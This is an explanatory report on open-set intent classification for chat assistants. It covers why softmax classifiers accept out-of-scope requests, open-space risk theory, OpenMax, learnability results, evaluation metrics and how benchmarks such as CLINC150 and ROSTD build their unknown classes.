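# Open-set intent classification and the detection of out-of-scope user requests

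## Intents, scope and the requests that fit no intent

A task-oriented dialogue system, such as a bank's chat assistant, does particular jobs for people who write or speak to it in ordinary language. Its developers list the goals it can serve, such as "check balance" or "transfer money". Each goal is an intent, and each message from a user is an utterance. Intent classification assigns an utterance to an intent, which determines what the system does next.

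Users rarely know which intents a system supports, and some of their requests fit none of them. Open-set intent classification is the task of matching requests to intents and detecting those that match none, which most researchers call out-of-scope (OOS). Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, illustrate the problem with a personal-finance assistant. The assistant correctly answers a question about a balance, then misclassifies an unsupported request as a supported one and gives an unrelated reply. When it recognizes a request as out of scope, it gives a fallback, which is a reply for rejected requests.

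### From an utterance to an action

A typical classifier first turns the utterance into an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents it. The usual tool is an encoder such as BERT, a neural network that learned about language by predicting missing words. In *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary*, Zhang, Xu and Lin (2020) average the vectors that BERT produces for the pieces of the sentence and pass the average through one more layer. The embedding has 768 numbers in the models that Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) tested in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*

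The classifier then computes one score per intent. For intent *k* it multiplies the embedding *h* by a set of learned weights and adds a constant: *s<sub>k</sub>* = *w<sub>k</sub>* · *h* + *b<sub>k</sub>*. A function called softmax converts the *K* scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + \dots + e^{s_K}}$$

The intent with the largest probability wins, and the system runs whatever action its developers attached to that intent.

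A bank assistant might have three intents: check balance, transfer money and report a lost card. If a user asks for tomorrow's weather in Madrid, the intents might score 1.2, 0.4 and −0.3. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 60%, 27% and 13%, so the assistant reads out the user's balance. Because the three probabilities must add up to 100%, the largest can never fall below a third, and no probability is left for "none of these". The probabilities also don't show how badly the request fits all three intents, because softmax uses only the differences between scores. Subtracting 10 from every score, as if every match were far worse, would leave the probabilities unchanged.

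A classifier can also give a high probability to an input that fits none of its classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and it classified the noise as a digit with an average probability of 91%. Magdy (2023), a developer using Microsoft's language service, reported in the forum post *Azure Language Studio Clu* that he had defined an intent for requesting transport, typed the single word "don't" as a test, and got a 97% match.

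Commercial platforms add a fallback to this design. According to Google Cloud's *Intent matching*, the top intent matches only if its score reaches a threshold; otherwise the system uses a fallback intent, if the developer has created one. Microsoft's *None intent* describes a similar design, in which a compulsory "None" intent replaces any top intent that scores too low. Current research systems still use thresholds. In *NADI 2026* (2026), an Arabic speech-processing competition, the two highest-ranked teams on one intent task both assigned low-confidence utterances to an unknown class.

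### Scope is a relation

An utterance is out of scope for a system when the goal it expresses matches none of the intents that the system supports. Scope therefore depends on the system's list of intents as well as on the request. "How are my sports teams doing" is out of scope in CLINC150, the test collection of 150 intents that Larson and colleagues built, but would be an ordinary request to a sports app. When developers add an intent to a system, requests that match it come into scope.

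In deployed systems, too, whether a request is in scope depends on the assistant's purpose. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes an assistant for scientists who deposit protein structures in a public archive. The assistant accepts questions about validation reports and declines job applications. A recruiter's assistant would do the reverse. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to analyze text written to hijack AI systems, which is legitimate work for a security-analysis agent but outside the job of a travel planner.

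Sometimes the wording of a request gives no clue that it is out of scope. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2026) describes a citizen who asks the wrong public office to renew a document. The right office may receive the same sentence every day. The request is out of scope because a different office renews that document, and a classifier can take this into account only if its training data or instructions include it.

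Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues split out-of-scope requests by subject. A request to a banking assistant for a banking service it does not offer is near out-of-scope, because it is unsupported but in the same subject area as the supported intents. A request for an online TV show is far out-of-scope, because the assistant does not deal with that subject. These terms are also relative to the list of supported intents, and the border between them is a matter of judgment. Near requests are generally harder to catch.

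### Out of scope and out of distribution

A system can support a request that is statistically unlike its training data. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, distinguish two kinds of change. In a background shift, the style or setting of the text changes but the possible labels stay the same, as when a system trained on film reviews receives book reviews. Out-of-scope requests are examples of the second kind, semantic shift, in which a new class appears, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers.

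One of their experiments shows what goes wrong if a designer treats the two alike. A classifier trained to tell favorable from unfavorable film reviews got 93.8% right on film reviews and 94.4% right on Yelp reviews of businesses. But a separate model, which scored how unfamiliar each text was, rated the Yelp review as less familiar than the film review in 98.7% of pairs. A system that rejected unfamiliar texts would therefore have discarded mostly correct answers. The experiment tested sentiment, not intent, but the same lesson applies to an intent classifier when a customer writes in slang.

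### Requests that are easy to mistake for out-of-scope ones

"Am i broke yet" is an unusual way to ask the bank assistant for a balance, but it is in scope. In *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (2023), Qian, Qi and colleagues, who worked on IBM's platform for building chatbots, list spelling errors, repeated characters, emojis and slang as normal features of what customers type. In *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (2026), Erlygin and Zaytsev point out that systems wrongly reject oddly phrased requests because the embeddings of these requests are far from the center of their own intent.

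An ambiguous request fits more than one supported intent. "Savings account please", for example, could be asking for a balance or for a transfer. A classifier can give every intent a low probability for such a request, just as it can for a request that fits no intent. Qian and colleagues give the related case of a user who asks to talk to an agent about a retirement account, in a system where "agent" and "retirement account" are both intents. The right answer is "agent", but the probability splits between the two, so a method that treats a low top probability as a sign of an unsupported request may reject a valid one. Datasets differ in how they label ambiguity. In *RAILS* (2026), a system that uses a language model to group utterances, the prompt for one dataset assigns unclear and ambiguous utterances to a separate "NOISE" label. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang,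 Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes a dialogue dataset, STAR, in which turns marked "ambiguous" count among the unknown examples.

A single utterance can also express two intents. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues quote a customer who wants to make a transfer but first wants to know the balance. Both intents are on the bank's list and their order matters, but a classifier that returns one label misses one of them. If the customer had asked for a balance and a taxi, only the balance request would be in scope, so it is safer to judge scope separately for each request within an utterance.

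Gibberish such as "fjdk sl" matches no intent, so strictly by the definition it is out of scope and a system should reject it. But it expresses no goal, so a developer looking through rejected messages for features to add will learn nothing from it. Larson and colleagues restrict "out of scope" to queries that users might reasonably make, which excludes gibberish. Gibberish is also hard to recognize, because companies invent product names that appear in no dictionary.

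Whether a request is harmful is separate from whether it is in scope. "Move my grandmother's savings into my account before she notices" is harmful but fits the transfer intent. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about configuring a clinical-research platform. A request for a diagnosis is outside that scope, and although the user means no harm and the answer might be correct, giving it could breach regulatory limits. Copty and colleagues separate the categories by checking for them in a fixed order. A request with an explicit attack objective is malicious, whatever its subject. Without one, a request is abusive if the user is deliberately trying to turn the agent to some other purpose. An innocent request outside the agent's purpose is out-of-scope, and everything else is benign.

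### Names in the literature

Papers use many names for this idea. Zhang, Xu and Lin write "open intent" and group everything unsupported into one extra class, so a system with *n* intents has *n* + 1 possible answers. *DROID* (2025) places out-of-scope detection within "open-set intent recognition". *Unsupervised Multimodal Intent Discovery via MLLM-Guided Concept Generation and Semantic Propagation* (2026) uses "open intent detection" for separating known from unknown requests, and treats grouping the unknown ones into new intents as a further task. Lang and colleagues add anomaly detection, outlier detection and novelty detection as near-synonyms.

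The abbreviation OOD has different meanings in different papers. Lang and colleagues use it for "out-of-distribution". Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues use it for "out-of-domain" and apply it only to far requests, which they label OOD-OOS, while they label near ones ID-OOS. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues use "out-of-domain" for any unsupported intent. From here on, this report uses "out-of-scope", "near out-of-scope" and "far out-of-scope", even when the paper under discussion uses other terms, and uses "out-of-distribution" only for a statistical difference from the training data.

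### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a tester sends the three-intent bank assistant 200 requests, 50 for each intent and 50 out of scope. The rows below show what the users wanted, and the columns show what the system did.

| | Balance | Transfer | Lost card | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 45 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 50 |
| Transfer | 3 | 40 | 1 | 6 | 50 |
| Lost card | 1 | 2 | 41 | 6 | 50 |
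| Out of scope | 12 | 6 | 2 | 30 | 50 |

A false acceptance is an out-of-scope request that the system assigns to a supported intent. There are 12 + 6 + 2 = 20 of these, or 40% of the out-of-scope requests. A false rejection is an in-scope request that the system treats as out of scope. There are 3 + 6 + 6 = 15 of these, or 10% of the 150 in-scope requests. The system assigns another nine in-scope requests to the wrong intent, an error that Erlygin and Zaytsev call misidentification.

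In-scope accuracy is the share of supported requests that reach the right intent, here (45 + 40 + 41) / 150 = 84%. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues count a rejected in-scope request as wrong, so both false rejections and misidentifications lower this figure. OOS recall is the share of out-of-scope requests that the system rejects, 30 / 50 = 60%. OOS precision is the share of rejected requests that are out of scope, 30 / 45 = 67%, and it depends on how common out-of-scope requests are in the test.

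Each of these metrics can mislead when read alone. A system that rejected everything would have an OOS recall of 100% but an in-scope accuracy of zero. Larson and colleagues report recall but not precision, arguing that a false acceptance gives the user a completely wrong response, whereas a false rejection only prompts another try. That argument is reasonable for a single exchange, but less so for a customer whose requests the system keeps rejecting. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), a study of how to keep language models to a set domain, also warns that false rejections may fall unevenly across groups of users.

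Many papers summarize the whole table with one number, macro F1. The F1 of a class is the harmonic mean of its precision *P* and recall *R*, 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), and macro F1 is the plain average of F1 over all classes, including out-of-scope. For this table, the four F1 values are 81%, 80%, 87% and 63%, so macro F1 is 78%. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, warns that some papers use the same name for another formula, which averages precision and recall over the classes first and then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. The two formulas agree here to within half a percentage point, but they can differ by as much as 50 percentage points.

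A larger problem is that the average can hide poor performance on the out-of-scope class, which matters most here. With 150 intents, that class contributes 1/151 of the score, less than one percentage point. The effect is visible even with few classes. In a test by Zhang, Xu and Lin with five known classes, a simple baseline had a macro F1 of 37.85% overall but an F1 of only 13.03% on the open class. They therefore also report the known and open classes separately, as do Qian and colleagues.

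Unlike these measures, AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the threshold, the score at which the system switches from accepting to rejecting. Hendrycks and Gimpel explain AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The positive examples are usually the in-scope requests. If three in-scope requests score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.55 and two out-of-scope requests score 0.6 and 0.3, the in-scope request scores higher in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 83%. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

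A deployed system still needs a threshold, so some papers also report FPR95, the share of out-of-scope requests that the system accepts when the threshold is set to accept at least 95% of in-scope ones. A method can have a high AUROC and still accept many out-of-scope requests at this threshold. Across their test collections, Qian and colleagues' best method had an AUROC of 92.64% but an FPR95 of 27.20%, so it accepted more than a quarter of the out-of-scope requests.

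They add that businesses tend to watch the containment rate instead, which is the share of conversations in which poor quality does not lead the chatbot to hand over to a human agent. This rate can be measured only after launch, so the other figures are needed beforehand. It can also overstate the chatbot's performance, since a customer who gets a wrong answer and gives up counts as contained.

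## The theory of open-set recognition and how far it carries over to language

The theory of open-set recognition comes from computer vision. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) first formally defined the problem, starting with programs that look for one kind of object among many. For example, a biologist's program might have to find one species of fish. Its developers can collect photographs of that fish and of some other things, but never of everything that might appear on camera. The program must therefore limit what it accepts using only the examples it has.

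### Open space and its risk

The program represents each image as a point *x* in a space with *d* dimensions. Open space is the part of that space far from all the known examples, where the training data give no good reason to assign the label. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 where the program accepts an input as the class of interest and 0 elsewhere. Scheirer and colleagues draw a large ball *S<sub>o</sub>* that contains the training examples of the class and the accepted open space *O*, and define open space risk as a ratio of two volumes:

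$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

The lower integral measures everything the program accepts, and the upper one measures the accepted part that lies in open space. If the program accepts ten units of volume and four of them are in open space, the risk is 40%. Despite its name, this number is not the probability of a mistake, because it doesn't depend on how often unknown inputs turn up in the accepted region. Scheirer and colleagues offer it as one of several possible definitions.

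A program could bring the risk close to zero by accepting only points almost identical to its training examples, but it would then reject most new photographs of the right fish. The formal objective therefore adds a second term:

$$\min_f \; \big[ R_O(f) + \lambda_r R_E(f) \big]$$

Here *R<sub>E</sub>* is the empirical risk, which measures errors on the training examples of known classes, and the constant *λ<sub>r</sub>* sets how much those errors count. A larger *λ<sub>r</sub>* gives more priority to fitting the known examples and less to keeping the region around them tight.

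### Why ordinary classifiers accept too much

A linear classifier has a flat boundary and accepts everything on one side of it, however far away. To calculate the open space risk, Scheirer and colleagues put a ball of radius *r<sub>y</sub>* around the training data and a larger one of radius *r<sub>o</sub>* around that, and treat the shell between them as open space. In *d* dimensions, the risk is about 1 − (*r<sub>y</sub>*/*r<sub>o</sub>*)<sup>*d*</sup>, which approaches 1 as the outer ball grows. With *d* = 2, an outer ball ten times as wide gives a risk of about 99%. The risk is a ratio that can never exceed 1, so "unbounded open space risk" means that the accepted region extends infinitely.

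In 768 dimensions, the size of a typical BERT embedding, an outer ball only 1% wider than the inner one gives a risk of 99.95%. Almost all the volume of such a ball lies near its surface, whether or not any real input lands there, so volume is a crude guide to danger in the spaces that language models use.

Softmax has the same weakness. It divides the whole space among the known classes, and a confidence threshold rejects inputs only where two or more classes have similar scores. Suppose a classifier that adds no constants to its scores gives an embedding scores of 2 and 1 for two intents. The top probability is *e*²/(*e*² + *e*¹), or 73%. Multiplying the embedding by five multiplies both scores by five, to 10 and 5, which raises the top probability to 99.3%. A threshold of 90% would reject the original point and accept the one five times farther from the origin, even if no training example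 lies near it. Constants would change these figures, but they matter less as the distance from the origin grows.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved a general version for ReLU networks, a very common type whose units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many regions and behaves linearly inside each. An input moving away from the origin along almost any line eventually enters a region it never leaves, and from there the network's confidence climbs toward 100%, as in the example. The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical weights within a region, which is nearly always true of a trained network.

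Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, does not help because the scores still grow without limit. Other designs avoid the problem. In a radial basis function network, each training example's influence fades with distance. Hein and colleagues show that this network's probabilities approach an even split far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a specially built extra class can outweigh the original classes far from the data.

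### OpenMax

OpenMax, the best-known method to come out of this theory, also adds a class. Bendale and Boult (2015) designed it in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* to replace softmax in a network already trained on the known classes. It checks whether the whole pattern of scores is normal for the highest-scoring class. A photograph of a hammerhead shark usually gets high scores for other sharks and large fish too, so an image that scores high for "hammerhead" and very low for every other fish is suspicious.

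To prepare, OpenMax takes the training examples that the network classifies correctly and averages their score vectors within each class to get a typical pattern for that class. It then measures how far each of these examples lies from its class average and keeps only the largest distances, 20 per class in the main experiments. It fits a Weibull distribution, which statisticians use to model extreme values, to each class's distances. The fitted curve converts a new input's distance from the class average into a probability *F* that the input is an outlier for that class.

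When a new input arrives, OpenMax ranks the classes by score and revises the top *α* of them, ten in the experiments. The class at rank *i* gets the weight

$$\omega_i = 1 - \frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha}\,F_i$$

OpenMax multiplies each class's score by its weight and adds up the amounts removed to get the score for a new "unknown" class. It then applies softmax to all the scores, including the new one. The system rejects the input if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

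Suppose the bank assistant from the previous section gives a request scores of 8, 2 and 1, and OpenMax revises all three. Ordinary softmax would give "check balance" a probability of 99.7%. But the pattern of scores is far from the averages for the top two intents, so *F* is 0.9 for both. The lowest-ranked intent always keeps a weight of 1.

| Class | Original score | Weight | Revised score | Probability |
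|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check balance | 8 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 9.7% |
| Transfer money | 2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.6% |
| Report lost card | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.1% |
| Unknown | – | – | 5.4 | 87.6% |

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images with a network trained on 1,000 categories. Of these images, 50,000 came from the training categories, 15,000 came from other categories, and 15,000 were "fooling" images, artificial patterns that look meaningless to people but that networks classify with high confidence. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, a gain of about 4.3 percentage points.

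Bendale and Boult also proved that a threshold on the unknown probability limits open space risk in the space of scores, using theorems from *Towards Open World Recognition* (2014). The threshold limits the region that the system accepts, but unknown inputs can still fall inside it. For instance, they expect OpenMax to fail to reject an unfamiliar type of shark because its scores will resemble those of a known type. Such an image is the visual counterpart of a near out-of-scope request. Boult and several colleagues later surveyed the field in *Learning and the Unknown* and concluded that methods with provable limits on this risk were still not good enough for deep networks.

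### Accuracy on the known classes

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, asked whether open-set recognition needs special methods. On the standard small image benchmarks, they found a correlation of 0.95 between a classifier's accuracy on known classes and its AUROC for separating known classes from unknown ones. For a range of networks on ImageNet, a much larger collection, the correlation was 0.88 when the unknown categories were close in meaning to the known ones and 0.63 when they were distant. Within a single family of networks, the correlation was almost perfect.

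They then took the simplest detector, a plain classifier with a confidence threshold, and trained the classifier longer and on more varied images to make it more accurate. On the TinyImageNet benchmark, the detector's AUROC rose from 57.7% to 82.7%. Using the largest raw score instead of the largest probability raised it to 83.0%, compared with 79.3% for the best earlier method. Raw scores retain information about their overall size that softmax discards.

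Vaze and colleagues base their explanation on calibration. A calibrated classifier is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. With unlimited data and a suitable training objective, a classifier becomes calibrated. They therefore suggest that more accurate classifiers are closer to being calibrated, and that low confidence from these classifiers is a better sign of an unknown class. The last step is weak because calibration concerns inputs from known classes. A classifier could be perfectly calibrated on banking requests and still assign 99% confidence to a question about the weather.

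A strong correlation does not mean that detection is good. In the ImageNet test, the raw-score method reached an AUROC of 78.7% on the distant categories and only 72.8% on the close ones. Closeness mattered far more than the number of unknown categories. Increasing that number from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered performance by only about 0.6 percentage points. One network, a vision transformer, departed from the general trend. Its pretraining data included pictures from the supposedly unknown categories. Language models have the same advantage, because their training text covers almost every subject a customer might raise.

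### When detection is learnable at all

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) investigated whether even better classifiers would face a limit that no amount of training removes. They consider an algorithm that trains only on examples of known classes, then must classify new inputs from those classes and reject all others. Detection is learnable for a specified collection of situations if a single algorithm gets as close as desired to the best possible result in every one of them as its training examples increase. Each situation consists of a distribution of known inputs, a distribution of unknown inputs, and the proportion in which the two mix.

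Fang and colleagues prove that if the collection includes every possible situation, detection is not learnable for any nontrivial family of classifiers. The main obstacle is overlap, where the same input can come from a known class or an unknown one. Suppose customers type "I want to cancel" both to stop a transfer, which the bank assistant supports, and to end an insurance policy, which it does not. If a share *α* of these messages is about insurance, accepting them is wrong with probability *α* and rejecting them is wrong with probability 1 − *α*. The better policy depends on whether *α* is above one half, and a training set of only supported requests contains no information about that.

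Even without the overlap, detection is not learnable if the classifiers can accept infinitely many inputs and their family has a finite VC dimension, a measure of how many different ways the family can label data. A finite VC dimension normally guarantees that learning works in ordinary classification, but it does not here because unknown inputs may lie anywhere the training examples do not.

The positive results hold only for narrower collections. If the number of possible distributions of known inputs is finite and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a "compatibility" condition holds. The condition requires a single classifier to come close to the best possible result both on the known classes and against every kind of unknown input in the collection. This is plausible when unknown inputs look very different from known ones. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody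 should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

A longer version of the work, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), reaches similar impossibility results for AUROC, so the difficulty goes beyond choosing a threshold. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider these results too pessimistic. They distinguish uniform from non-uniform learnability. Broadly, in learning theory, a uniform guarantee sets a single amount of data that is enough for every case, while a non-uniform one lets the amount depend on the case. Several of the negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement.

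The impossibility theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every situation in a collection, so they do not show that a particular detector will fail at a particular bank. The positive theorems show that some algorithm would succeed with enough data, which is little help to a developer who has 50 examples per intent and whose detector may not be that algorithm.

### From images to utterances

The argument that a classifier becomes ever more confident far from its training data carries over least well to language. It depends on inputs that can lie arbitrarily far from that data, and Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not strictly apply even to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. BERT rescales each output vector in its last step, so no message can have an embedding a thousand times farther out than usual. When an intent classifier is very confident about an unsupported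 request, the more likely reason is that the request's embedding points in much the same direction as those of a supported intent.

The finite length of messages also removes one obstacle in theory, but not in practice. Fang and colleagues show that, for fully connected networks and without overlap, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Messages of 20 word pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000 meet that condition, but there are about 10<sup>89</sup> of them. A related theorem, for a single known class, requires a family of classifiers that contains nearly every way of dividing the inputs into accepted and rejected. Overlap is probably more common in language than in photographs, since people write short messages and leave out whatever seems obvious to them.

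Pretraining can help a language encoder separate out-of-scope requests from in-scope ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. A detector that used distances between the network's internal features had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. The network's training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so it represented them similarly. A pretrained language encoder, in contrast, has already learned a great deal about topics such as weather and television before a bank trains it on banking requests. It can therefore keep many out-of-scope requests apart from banking ones, even though the open space around the bank's intents contains no training examples.

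That advantage is smaller close to the supported intents. Training on those intents teaches the encoder to separate them from one another, but does not specifically train it to preserve the difference between a service the bank offers and a similar one it does not. *DROID*, which starts from pretrained encoders, still describes out-of-scope detection as difficult.

Some evidence that the link between accuracy and detection holds for text comes from a dispute over a method that trains a classifier with artificial out-of-scope requests. Another team rebuilt the method and reported an AUROC of 88.79% on CLINC150, compared with the 95.4% its inventors had obtained. Zheng and Chen (2022), in *Accuracy on In-Domain Samples Matters When Building Out-of-Domain detectors*, replied for the inventors that the rebuilt classifier was poor. It classified 88% of in-scope requests correctly, whereas a basic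 neural network exceeds 93% and BERT reaches 97%. Even a plain classifier with a softmax threshold and no artificial requests had an AUROC of 92.86% in their tests.

This fits the pattern in vision, but Zheng and Chen made the diagnosis after the fact, without the other team's code, and they did not vary accuracy while keeping everything else the same. They also suspected that the other team's artificial requests were too similar to real ones and that its settings were poor. In text, as in images, better accuracy may improve detection without making it good. When Larson and colleagues introduced CLINC150, they found that classifiers that did well on supported intents still struggled to identify out-of-scope requests.

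Distance is harder to use with text. "Block my card" and "unblock my card" are opposite requests that differ by two letters, while "am i broke yet" and "check my balance" share no words but express the same intent. An embedding reflects subject and wording as well as the user's goal, and a distance combines all three into one number. Learned boundaries can set a different distance limit for each intent, but they can't separate the effects of subject, wording and goal on that number.

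Li and colleagues measured a similar effect in images. When they let a distance-based detector use only the directions in feature space most useful for finding a given set of unknown images, its AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But they needed the unknown images to find those directions, and directions chosen for one set made detection worse on others. The same numbers may not hold for text, but the reasoning applies. The features that distinguish weather requests from banking requests are unlikely to be the ones that distinguish a supported banking service from an unsupported one.

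The way a system builds its embeddings also matters, because averaging the vectors of all the tokens in a text can obscure the few words that count. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average with a method that uses the individual vectors. FPR95, for which lower is better, fell from 27.84% to 4.67% on a summarization dataset, but only from 77.08% to 70.37% on a translation dataset. Neither test involved intents, and the two results differ so much that the gain for a chat assistant is hard to predict.

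The theory also assumes that each class has a correct extent, which the program tries to discover. That is reasonable for species of fish. Vaze and colleagues proposed testing on types of birds, cars and aircraft because experts have already settled what counts as a separate class. The extent of an intent, however, depends on what each system's developers decide to support. Suppose two banks train on the same examples, but only one lets customers send money abroad. A detector that learns only from those examples will give the same answer at both banks when a customer asks to do so, and it will be wrong at one of them, however well it measures distance.

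## How benchmarks build the class of unknown requests

To test a detector, researchers need requests that they know to be out of scope. They can have people write such requests, remove some supported intents from an existing dataset and treat the requests for those intents as unknown, or label messages from real users. Scores can differ widely between datasets built in different ways. *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (Gangal, Arora and colleagues, 2019) reports that a plain classifier with a softmax threshold had an AUROC of 93.5% on a dataset whose unknown requests came from removed intents, but 70.8% on one whose unknown requests people had written to be out of scope. The two datasets also had different supported intents, so the origin of the unknown requests may not explain the whole gap.

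### Requests written to be out of scope

Larson and colleagues built CLINC150 by paying crowd workers 20 cents a task to write queries. The dataset has 22,500 in-scope queries and 1,200 out-of-scope queries. The in-scope queries cover 150 intents, with 150 queries each, in ten domains such as banking, travel, and kitchen and dining. To choose the intents, the researchers asked workers what they would say to an AI assistant on various topics and grouped the answers by hand. They then had workers rephrase example queries or respond to scenarios, such as needing to book a flight.

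Some of the out-of-scope queries were failed attempts to write a query for one of the 150 intents, and matched none of them. Workers wrote the rest in response to prompts on topics the researchers found on Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere. No prompt supplied more than four queries, which kept the collection varied. Only about 69% of the queries written for these prompts were out of scope, so someone who knew all 150 intents had to check them.

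The out-of-scope queries include "create a contact labeled mom" and "what's the extended zipcode for my address". They resemble the in-scope queries in style and often in topic, so a detector can't pick them out by their wording alone. Larson and colleagues also put all the in-scope queries from one worker into the same training, validation or test set, and did the same with all the out-of-scope queries from one prompt. Otherwise a classifier could score higher because it had already seen a worker's habits or a prompt's subject.

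Their first results, from 2019, became the standard reference point. BERT, trained with an extra class on 100 out-of-scope examples, classified 96.9% of in-scope queries correctly, but its out-of-scope recall was only 40.3%. With a threshold instead of the extra class, recall rose to 52.3% and in-scope accuracy was 96.2%. Training on 250 out-of-scope examples brought BERT's recall to 59.2%. The chatbot platform Rasa had the highest recall in any of their tests, 66.0%, with the same 250 examples and an in-scope accuracy of 90.9%.

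Recall also depended on the balance of the training data. When the researchers halved the number of in-scope examples but kept all 100 out-of-scope ones, Rasa's recall rose from 45.3% to 55.0%.

These figures are now out of date. Löwe and Silcock (2026), in *Agentic Clustering*, had language models sort the 5,500 test queries into categories or reject them. The system rejected 891 of the 1,000 out-of-scope queries and only 96 of the 4,500 in-scope ones. The test was not quite the same, because the models had drawn up their own categories after reading samples of the same queries.

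Gangal and colleagues created ROSTD, a collection of about 4,590 out-of-scope sentences, to accompany an existing set of 43,000 requests about alarms, reminders and weather. Annotators saw five examples of each supported intent, could scroll through more, and then wrote sentences that fit none of them. Two other people judged each sentence, and a third settled disagreements. About a third of the sentences are underspecified queries, and 28% are subjective questions, such as "What color goes well with navy blue?" Another 21% ask for actions the system can't perform, such as "fix a pot of coffee". Because the system supports so few subjects, many of the sentences are far out of scope.

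The instructions called for grammatical, sensible sentences, and the researchers later deleted anything shorter than three words. These rules exclude gibberish, but also much of what people type into a chat window.

Switching from removed intents to written requests can reverse the ranking of two methods. One method trains a language model on the in-scope sentences and rejects any sentence to which the model assigns a low probability. On ROSTD, this method had an AUROC of 95.4%, compared with 70.8% for the plain classifier. On SNIPS, a dataset of seven intents from which Gangal and colleagues removed some, the language model scored 81.7% and the plain classifier 93.5%.

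### Intents removed from training

The held-out-intent protocol doesn't require researchers to write new requests. They take a dataset in which every request has an intent, randomly choose some intents to treat as known, and remove the others from the training data. The test includes requests with the removed intents, and the correct answer for all of these requests is "unknown".

Zhang, Xu and Lin ran this test with 25%, 50% and 75% of the intents known, averaging ten runs at each percentage. They used CLINC150, BANKING77 (13,083 customer-service questions in 77 banking intents) and StackOverflow (20,000 titles of technical questions in 20 classes). The protocol was still in use in 2026, when Xu, Kang and Lü reported results on the same datasets and percentages in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*.

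The share of known intents changes the score even if the detector behaves the same way. Suppose a detector rejects 90% of unknown requests and 10% of known ones. In a test of 1,000 requests, 750 of them unknown, it rejects 675 unknown and 25 known requests, so its precision on the unknown class is 96% and its F1 is 93%. If only 250 are unknown, it rejects 225 unknown and 75 known requests, so precision falls to 75% and F1 to 82%.

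A system that rejects every request is a useful baseline. Its recall on unknown requests is 100%, and its precision equals the share of test requests that are unknown. BANKING77 has 40 test questions per intent, so its score is easy to calculate on that dataset. The table compares this baseline with two results from Zhang, Xu and Lin, one for a softmax threshold and one for their own method, which learns a boundary around each known intent.

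| Known intents | Unknown share of test | F1 on unknown class: reject everything | Softmax threshold | Learned boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 86% | 41% | 85% |
| 50% | 51% | 67% | 41% | 78% |
| 75% | 25% | 40% | 39% | 66% |

When only a quarter of the intents are known, three quarters of the test requests are unknown, and a system that rejected everything would score slightly better on the unknown class than the learned boundaries do. An F1 of 85% on that class is therefore unimpressive. Rejecting everything would also get 75% of all answers right, against 79% for the learned boundaries. Such a system would be useless to a customer, and its macro F1 would be only about 4%, against 72% for the learned boundaries.

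The share of known intents also affects how hard the unknown requests are to detect. CLINC150 has an average of 15 intents per domain, so about four remain in each domain when 25% are known and about eleven when 75% are known. At the higher share, a removed intent has more supported neighbors that a classifier could mistake it for. Xu and colleagues say that every method's F1 on the unknown class falls as the known share grows, and they attribute the fall to this overlap. But the arithmetic above would produce a fall even if the overlap stayed the same, and in their own results the score for a softmax threshold on StackOverflow rises from 12% to 38%.

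The results of their new method show why scores on the known intents need a separate column. With a quarter of the intents known, the method reaches an F1 of 94% on the unknown class of BANKING77, well above the score for rejecting everything. But on CLINC150 with three quarters known, its F1 on the known intents is 66%, compared with 89% for the older learned boundaries.

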